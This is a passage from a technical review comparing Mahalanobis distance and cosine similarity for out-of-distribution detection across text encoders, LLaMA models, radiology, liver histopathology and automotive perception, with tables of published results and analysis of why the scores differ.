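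Which detector ranks first also depends on which others are compared. On VGG-13, Mahalanobis++ would clearly win a comparison of only the two Mahalanobis scores, although neither was often among the best of the 22 scores. *One Model, Many Behaviors* likewise found no detector that was best for every way of training a ResNet-50.

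## Evidence from text, medical images and driving

Most of the comparisons so far use photographs of everyday objects. Four studies from other fields computed both scores from the same features, and neither score was better in all of them. Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on fine-tuned text networks. Cosine similarity did much better on language models when only a few examples were available, slightly better on chest X-rays and clearly better on road users. None of the four studies mentions scaling feature vectors to length one for the Mahalanobis score, which improved that score on most ImageNet networks. Cosine similarity's advantage could therefore come partly from ignoring vector length.

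### Fine-tuned text encoders

A dialogue system sorts each request into an intent, such as making a transfer or checking a balance, and must also detect requests it can't handle. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, compared detectors for this task on several text networks. The best network was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT pretrained on more varied text. With RoBERTa fine-tuned on the 150 intents of CLINC150, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 7.3%, compared with 12.5% for softmax confidence. It also beat softmax confidence on the two other datasets, ROSTD and SNIPS. With a small convolutional network on SNIPS, however, its AUROC was 87.1%, compared with 93.7% for softmax confidence.

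Podolskiy and colleagues measured angles in the fine-tuned RoBERTa but didn't test a cosine score. The cosine between two CLINC150 class means was 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The lengths of the class means varied by only about 1%, and requests had an average cosine of 0.96 with the mean of their own class. Classes this tight and well separated in direction look ideal for cosine similarity.

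Two other results from the same paper suggest that cosine similarity would still have done worse than Mahalanobis distance. First, Euclidean distance did far worse than Mahalanobis distance, and when all class means have the same length, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can rank inputs differently only because the inputs' feature vectors differ in length. Second, the researchers plotted how much each direction added to the Mahalanobis distance and found that unfamiliar requests stood out beyond roughly the 150th direction, where familiar requests vary little. Kamoi and Kobayashi had found the same pattern with images of house numbers. Cosine similarity doesn't give these low-variance directions extra weight, as Mahalanobis distance does.

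Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, tested both scores directly. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on four datasets, two of film reviews (SST2 and IMDB), one of questions (TREC-10) and one of newsgroup posts (20NG), and used texts from other tasks as OOD data. They also tried adding two contrastive losses. The first compares cosines. The second, a margin loss, pulls texts of the same class together in Euclidean distance and pushes other classes away until they are farther apart than any two texts of one class in the batch. The FPR95 values, averaged over the four datasets, were:

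| Training | Mahalanobis | Cosine | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3% | 9.7% | 35.0% |
| With cosine-based contrastive loss | 10.5% | 13.0% | 46.3% |
| With margin loss | 1.7% | 3.8% | 33.7% |

Mahalanobis distance outperformed cosine similarity by two to three points each time. With ordinary training, it had the higher AUROC on 22 of the 26 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. Even when Zhou and colleagues trained for angles by using cosine distances in the margin loss, the Mahalanobis score had the lower FPR95, at 3.0% versus 5.3% for the cosine score.

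The two scores in each row use the same features, but they differ in more than the covariance. Zhou and colleagues' cosine score compares an input with the closest single example instead of a class mean, and their Mahalanobis score uses raw features. They also fitted both scores on small validation sets. RoBERTa-large has 1,024 features and TREC-10 has only 545 validation examples in six classes, so the covariance had no inverse. They used a pseudoinverse, which ignores at least 485 directions. TREC-10 was the only dataset on which cosine similarity had the lower average FPR95 with ordinary training (2.3% against 2.7%). But SST2, with 872 validation examples, also has too few for the covariance to have an inverse, and Mahalanobis distance had the lower FPR95 there by 5.3 points.

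These OOD texts all come from different tasks, so the tests are fairly easy. Zhou and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they held out one class of a dataset as OOD data. With ordinary training, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score fell to 75.5% on TREC-10 and 77.2% on the newsgroup posts, less than two points above softmax confidence. They report no cosine results for this test.

*Research and application of Transformer based anomaly detection model* (2024), a literature review, also concludes that Mahalanobis distance has some advantage on transformers but no absolute lead. The review relies partly on Zhou and colleagues' results, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

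### Large language models

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, reached the opposite conclusion with LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Using the features of the last token (a token is a word or part of one), they concluded that cosine similarity outperformed the other detectors. Their results with frozen models are more mixed. With all the available examples, Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC in 10 of 16 comparisons, cosine similarity had the higher AUROC in five, and the two tied in one.

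When the OOD texts came from another task, both scores had AUROCs of at least 99%, so there was little left to compare. The near-OOD tests used requests from one area of CLINC150, banking or travel, with half of the intents as ID and the other half as OOD:

| Frozen model | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 89.6% | 89.1% | 89.5% | 88.7% |
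| LLaMA-13B | 90.5% | 90.3% | 94.2% | 92.2% |
| LLaMA-30B | 89.5% | 91.0% | 92.6% | 92.8% |
| LLaMA-65B | 95.1% | 95.6% | 95.9% | 97.6% |

Mahalanobis distance did better on the two smaller models and cosine similarity on the two larger ones. The gaps in FPR95 on travel requests were larger in both directions. With LLaMA-13B, FPR95 was 48.5% for Mahalanobis distance and 73.0% for cosine similarity, while with LLaMA-65B it was 18.2% and 7.6%, respectively.

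Cosine similarity had a much clearer advantage with few examples. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to write out the name of the correct class, and gave the detectors as many examples per class as the model had for training. The AUROC values were:

| Examples per class | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Average of four datasets, Mahalanobis | Average of four datasets, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
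| 1 | 50.0% | 90.5% | 50.0% | 94.0% |
| 5 | 86.3% | 96.2% | 90.5% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 93.7% | 96.8% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| All | 95.8% | 96.4% | 98.2% | 98.2% |

Direct comparisons of the two scores with so few examples are rare, but the results here agree with the theory. With one example per class, each example is its own class mean, so every deviation from the mean is zero. The covariance matrix and its pseudoinverse therefore contain only zeros, which gives every input a Mahalanobis distance of zero and an AUROC of exactly 50%. The cosine score needs only a direction, and one example is enough to provide a usable one.

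(Liu and colleagues refer to Zhou and colleagues for their cosine score, so it probably also uses the closest example. With one example per class, that is the same as using the class mean.)

### Does an even spread of features explain the result?

Liu and colleagues attribute cosine similarity's success to the shape of the feature space. They argue that angles are uninformative in BERT-like networks, which place all sentence features in a narrow cone. Language models spread these features more evenly over directions. Liu and colleagues measured unevenness as the average cosine between the features of different sentences, which on CLINC150 was 0.47 for LLaMA-7B and 0.999 for RoBERTa-large.

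The contrast is real, but an average cosine of 0.47 means the vectors are far from evenly spread over all directions. LLaMA-7B has 4,096 features, and evenly spread vectors would have an average cosine close to zero.

The measure also doesn't capture the kind of unevenness that separates the two scores. If $u_1,\dots,u_n$ are the feature vectors scaled to length one, then for large $n$ the average cosine between different vectors is approximately

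$$\left\|\frac1n\sum_i u_i\right\|^2$$

The average cosine is the squared length of the average direction, so it measures how strongly the vectors point in a shared direction, but not how they vary around it. If half the vectors lie near (10, 0) and half near (−10, 0), their average cosine is about zero. That value would indicate a perfectly even spread of directions, although nearly all the variance is along one axis.

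A narrow cone doesn't have to make angles uninformative either. Write each feature vector as $m+e$, where the shared part $m$ is much longer than the individual part $e$. Then

$$1-\cos(z,z')\approx\frac{\|e_\perp-e'_\perp\|^2}{2\|m\|^2}$$

where $e_\perp$ is the part of $e$ at right angles to $m$. All the cosines are close to 1, but they rank inputs by Euclidean distance in the remaining directions. A detector can still use that ranking. What matters is whether the remaining spread is even, since Euclidean distance gives every direction equal weight.

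The results on RoBERTa are mixed. With the frozen network and newsgroup posts as ID data, both scores had an AUROC of 99.8%, even if the network's embeddings lie in a narrow cone. With film reviews as ID data, cosine similarity had an AUROC of 91.9% and Mahalanobis distance 97.1%.

Liu and colleagues also attribute the errors of a fine-tuned RoBERTa on banking requests to the cone. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 82.1% on these requests, and cosine similarity 79.3%. But Podolskiy and colleagues found that the class means of a fine-tuned RoBERTa lie at right angles to one another. Their figures for CLINC150 imply an average cosine between requests of less than 0.01, so by Liu and colleagues' measure the embeddings are spread far more evenly than those of LLaMA-7B. Fine-tuning seems to remove the cone, so the cone can't easily explain the errors that remain.

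The number of examples is a simpler explanation. On average over the four datasets, cosine similarity's lead in AUROC shrank from 44 points with one example per class to 7 with five, less than 2 with ten and almost nothing with all the examples. Even the full set was small in the banking and travel tests, because CLINC150 has about 20 validation requests per intent and half of the intents in one area provide roughly 150. A covariance estimated from 150 requests describes the spread in fewer than 150 directions, while LLaMA-7B's features have 4,096 dimensions and LLaMA-65B's have 8,192. The shortage of examples could also be why cosine similarity led on the larger models, though Liu and colleagues didn't vary the number of examples for those models. They report the average cosine only for LLaMA-7B, and with that model frozen, cosine similarity did better in only one of the four tests.

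Cosine similarity also had a small lead over Mahalanobis distance on two other models. Its AUROC was 97.0% against 96.7% with LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on banking requests, and 93.2% against 92.1% with OPT-6.7B. Storing LLaMA-7B's weights in 8-bit instead of 32-bit form lowered the AUROC of both methods by three to four points on film reviews.

### Averaged tokens and newer systems

These language models are now old, and direct comparisons on current ones are hard to find. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) studies how to screen queries to a system that answers questions from a collection of documents, which has become a common task. Its baselines include Mahalanobis distance to a single mean and the kNN score, both computed from query features. The proposed method keeps only some principal components of those features, and two rules for selecting them worked about equally well.

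Text detectors also need a way to turn many tokens into one feature vector. Liu and colleagues used the last token, but some detectors average all of them. *AP-OOD* points out that averaging can erase the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. Suppose a familiar text has two tokens with features (2, 1) and (0, 1), and an unfamiliar one has tokens at (1, 2) and (1, 0). Both average to (1, 1), so any score computed from the average, whether cosine or Mahalanobis, is the same for both texts. AP-OOD instead uses attention pooling, which gives tokens unequal weights, so its gains come from a step before either score is computed.

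### CT scans and chest X-rays

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) computed both scores for radiology images. Both scores use one mean vector for all the familiar images, and Mahalanobis distance also uses one covariance matrix. The detector flags an image if its score is more than three standard deviations above or below the average score of the training images.

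In the CT task, horizontal slices of the body were ID and vertical ones OOD, all shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. In the chest task, adult chest X-rays were ID, while bone X-rays and CT, MRI and ultrasound images were OOD. The researchers compared three feature extractors for each task: a network with ordinary classification training, one with contrastive training, and an autoencoder, which learns without labels to compress and reconstruct images.

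| Task and extractor | Cosine, OOD flagged | Cosine, ID accepted | Mahalanobis, OOD flagged | Mahalanobis, ID accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, autoencoder | 1.4% | 98.9% | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| CT, ordinary ResNet-18 | 98.5% | 83.0% | 97.7% | 84.9% |
| CT, contrastive ResNet-18 | 98.0% | 84.8% | 96.6% | 84.9% |
| Chest, autoencoder | 91.2% | 94.4% | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| Chest, ordinary VGG16 | 98.4% | 99.1% | 97.1% | 98.5% |
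| Chest, contrastive VGG16 | 93.2% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 94.3% |

(The published table gives different cosine figures for the two ResNet-18s, including 88.4% of ID images accepted with contrastive training. The figures above are those in the article's text, and they match the preprint by Zamzmi and colleagues, so the published table is probably wrong.)

Cosine similarity was better on both measures only for the two trained chest networks, by 1.3 points or less. In the other cases it flagged more OOD images but also more familiar ones, an effect that a slightly different threshold could produce. The choice of extractor mattered far more than the choice of score. With the CT autoencoder, both scores flagged less than 2% of the OOD images, while with the ResNet-18s both flagged more than 96%.

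The CT result provides little evidence about unfamiliar images, however, because Zamzmi and colleagues trained the ResNet-18s on labelled examples of both horizontal and vertical slices. The chest networks are a better test because they were trained only to separate healthy from abnormal chest X-rays, with none of the other kinds of image in their training data.

The three-standard-deviation rule also shows why thresholds need held-out data. In any distribution, at most one ninth of the values (11.1%) can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. But the trained CT detectors rejected 15% to 17% of new horizontal slices, so the scores of these slices must have been distributed differently from those of the training slices that set the limits, even though both sets were ID.

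### Watching a stream of images

Zamzmi and colleagues also used the scores to notice when a hospital's images change over time. They simulated a clinic with 100 images a day and averaged each day's scores. A daily average hides a few odd images, so instead of judging each day separately they used a cumulative sum (CUSUM). For a score that falls on unfamiliar images, the sum after day $i$ is

$$S_i=\min(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-\mu+k)$$

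where $x_i$ is the day's average score, $\mu$ is the normal average, and $k$ is a small allowance for ordinary variation. An alarm goes off when $S_i$ falls below a limit, typically four standard deviations under zero. Suppose the daily average drops to two standard deviations below normal and stays there. No single day breaks the three-standard-deviation rule, but with $k$ at half a standard deviation the sum reaches −1.5, −3 and then −4.5, so the alarm goes off on the third day.

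In the CT simulation, the share of OOD images rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5% halfway through, and CUSUM raised an alarm two days later. Testing each daily average separately didn't detect the increase until the fourth day. Zamzmi and colleagues used only cosine similarity in these simulations, having chosen it for its results on single images, so we don't know whether Mahalanobis distance would have been slower.

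### Changed conditions and new content

Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, list seven things about medical images that can change between training and use: the imaging method, body part, viewing angle, image quality, acquisition protocol, disease or structure shown, and patient group. Zamzmi and colleagues' comparison of the two scores covers changes in viewing angle and imaging method, most of which a person would notice at once.

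For subtler changes, the paper reports a single set of results, apparently with cosine similarity. The detector flagged 85.4% of children's chest X-rays and accepted 85.1% of the adult ones. On adult X-rays from a Spanish hospital, it flagged 85.2% and accepted 82.6% of those from the original source. The acceptance rates are puzzling because the share of familiar images a detector accepts doesn't depend on the OOD images, so it should have stayed at 99.1%, as in the main chest test. Something else must also have changed, perhaps the limits or the choice of test images.

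In theory, Mahalanobis distance should be especially sensitive to changes in how images are acquired. If every training image comes from the same scanner, the features that respond to the scanner hardly vary, so even a slight deviation in them adds a lot to the distance. A new disease imaged with the same scanner may instead change features that already differ between the known diseases and so have a larger variance. *MaRS* found that unfamiliar pathology images stood out mainly in low-variance directions, which fits the first half of this argument. But none of the studies here tests both scores on both kinds of change.

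Sensitivity to a change of scanner isn't always useful. Hong and colleagues follow the view that a change should count as OOD only if it affects something relevant to the model's task. If the model can still read a chest X-ray from another hospital correctly, flagging it only creates work.

### Mouse livers, pixel by pixel

One medical study that does use normalised features is *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (Graf, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which comes from drug testing. The researchers fine-tuned DINOv2 to label each pixel in microscope images of mouse liver as healthy or as one of several known kinds of damage. They held out dying single cells and slide-preparation faults as OOD data. Their detector computes the Mahalanobis distance on unit-length features, but only to the mean of the predicted class.

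Mahalanobis distance missed far fewer OOD pixels than the scores based on logits or probabilities. With a separate threshold for each class, it labelled 0.1% of OOD pixels as healthy, compared with 20.7% for the energy score, the best of those alternatives. Graf and colleagues did not test cosine similarity, and they ruled out kNN because storing features for so many pixels would need too much memory.

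They did compare their detector with the original Mahalanobis score. At one fixed setting of the threshold the results were very similar, but over a range of settings their version gave fewer false alarms at almost the same rate of missed damage. Besides normalising the features, their version measures the distance only to the predicted class and averages features over shifted crops of the image. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much normalisation contributed. (Hein is an author of both this paper and *Mahalanobis++*.)

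The separate thresholds made a bigger difference. Scores for healthy tissue were much higher than scores for several kinds of damage, so a single threshold that suited healthy tissue rejected many pixels of known damage:

| Threshold | Known damage flagged as OOD | OOD mistaken for known damage | OOD mistaken for healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all classes | 28.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| One per class | 3.6% | 10.5% | 0.1% |

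The unequal scores suggest that a single covariance doesn't fit all the classes, even after normalisation. Despite the improvement, the detector now mistakes more unfamiliar damage for a known kind, which is acceptable when the aim is never to call damaged tissue healthy. The two rows use different acceptance rates for familiar pixels, 98.6% and 99.6%, so the separate thresholds don't account for the whole change.

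The detector's false alarms show that it is sensitive to appearance. Healthy liver with little stored sugar looks denser and pinker than most of the training tissue, and the detector flagged some of it as OOD. It also raised false alarms for pixels at the edge of the tissue.

### Road users

Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, first tried cosine similarity. That measure ignores how widely the features of a class are spread, so they also tried Mahalanobis distance, which did worse.

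Nitsch and colleagues used a classifier that recognises road users in cropped images from two driving datasets, KITTI with four classes and nuScenes with ten. The features are the logits, so each vector has only four or ten entries. Cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance both compare the input with the mean of the predicted class, and the Mahalanobis distance uses a separate covariance for each class. They converted the squared Mahalanobis distance into a probability with the chi-square distribution, which describes squared distances when features are Gaussian. This conversion keeps the ranking of inputs, except that very large distances may all round to a probability of zero and tie.

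They also tested a second training method, in which a generator network produces artificial images close to the boundaries between classes and the classifier learns to give all classes equal probability on them. The OOD images came from ImageNet. The results below are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), with either ID or OOD inputs as the positive class. Higher is better, but unlike with AUROC, the score from random guessing depends on how common the positive class is.

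| Data and training | ID positive: Mahalanobis | ID positive: cosine | ID positive: softmax | OOD positive: Mahalanobis | OOD positive: cosine | OOD positive: softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, ordinary | 76.1% | 81.3% | 62.1% | 65.2% | 80.1% | 86.4% |
| KITTI, generated images | 76.4% | 89.9% | 79.0% | 60.7% | 90.3% | 94.7% |
| nuScenes, ordinary | 65.9% | 88.8% | 64.5% | 64.4% | 82.8% | 81.7% |
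| nuScenes, generated images | 67.0% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 63.7% | 87.9% | 90.6% |

Cosine similarity beat Mahalanobis distance in all eight comparisons, by 5 to 30 points. Softmax confidence beat both in three of the four comparisons with OOD as the positive class. Nitsch and colleagues suggest this may be because some ImageNet pictures show cars and other familiar objects. They could not remove these pictures because the test images have no public labels.

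Some researchers suspect that a better estimate of the covariance would help Mahalanobis distance. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the main problem, because the covariance matrix has only 10 distinct entries for four logits and 55 for ten. The length of the logit vectors is a more likely cause. Ordinary training keeps lengthening them, so the logit vector of a car that the network recognises with unusual confidence can lie far beyond the mean of its class. The extra length increases the car's Mahalanobis distance, making it look more like an out-of-distribution input, but doesn't affect cosine similarity. Repeating the test with unit-length logits would settle the question, but nobody has done this.

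Training on the generated images helped cosine similarity more than Mahalanobis distance. With ID as the positive class, it raised the AUPR of cosine similarity by 8.5 points on KITTI and 2.7 on nuScenes, compared with 0.3 and 1.1 for Mahalanobis distance. There is a geometric reason to expect this. The training teaches the model to give unfamiliar inputs equal class probabilities, which require equal logits, such as (1, 1, 1, 1). If a class mean is (9, −3, −3, −3), the two vectors are at right angles and their cosine is zero, so the training pushes unfamiliar inputs towards low cosines.

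ImageNet pictures are also a poor substitute for what a car might encounter on the road. Nitsch and colleagues show only a few realistic cases, including a horse-drawn carriage in Vienna that cosine similarity detected as out-of-distribution and softmax confidence did not. They show no Mahalanobis result for the carriage.
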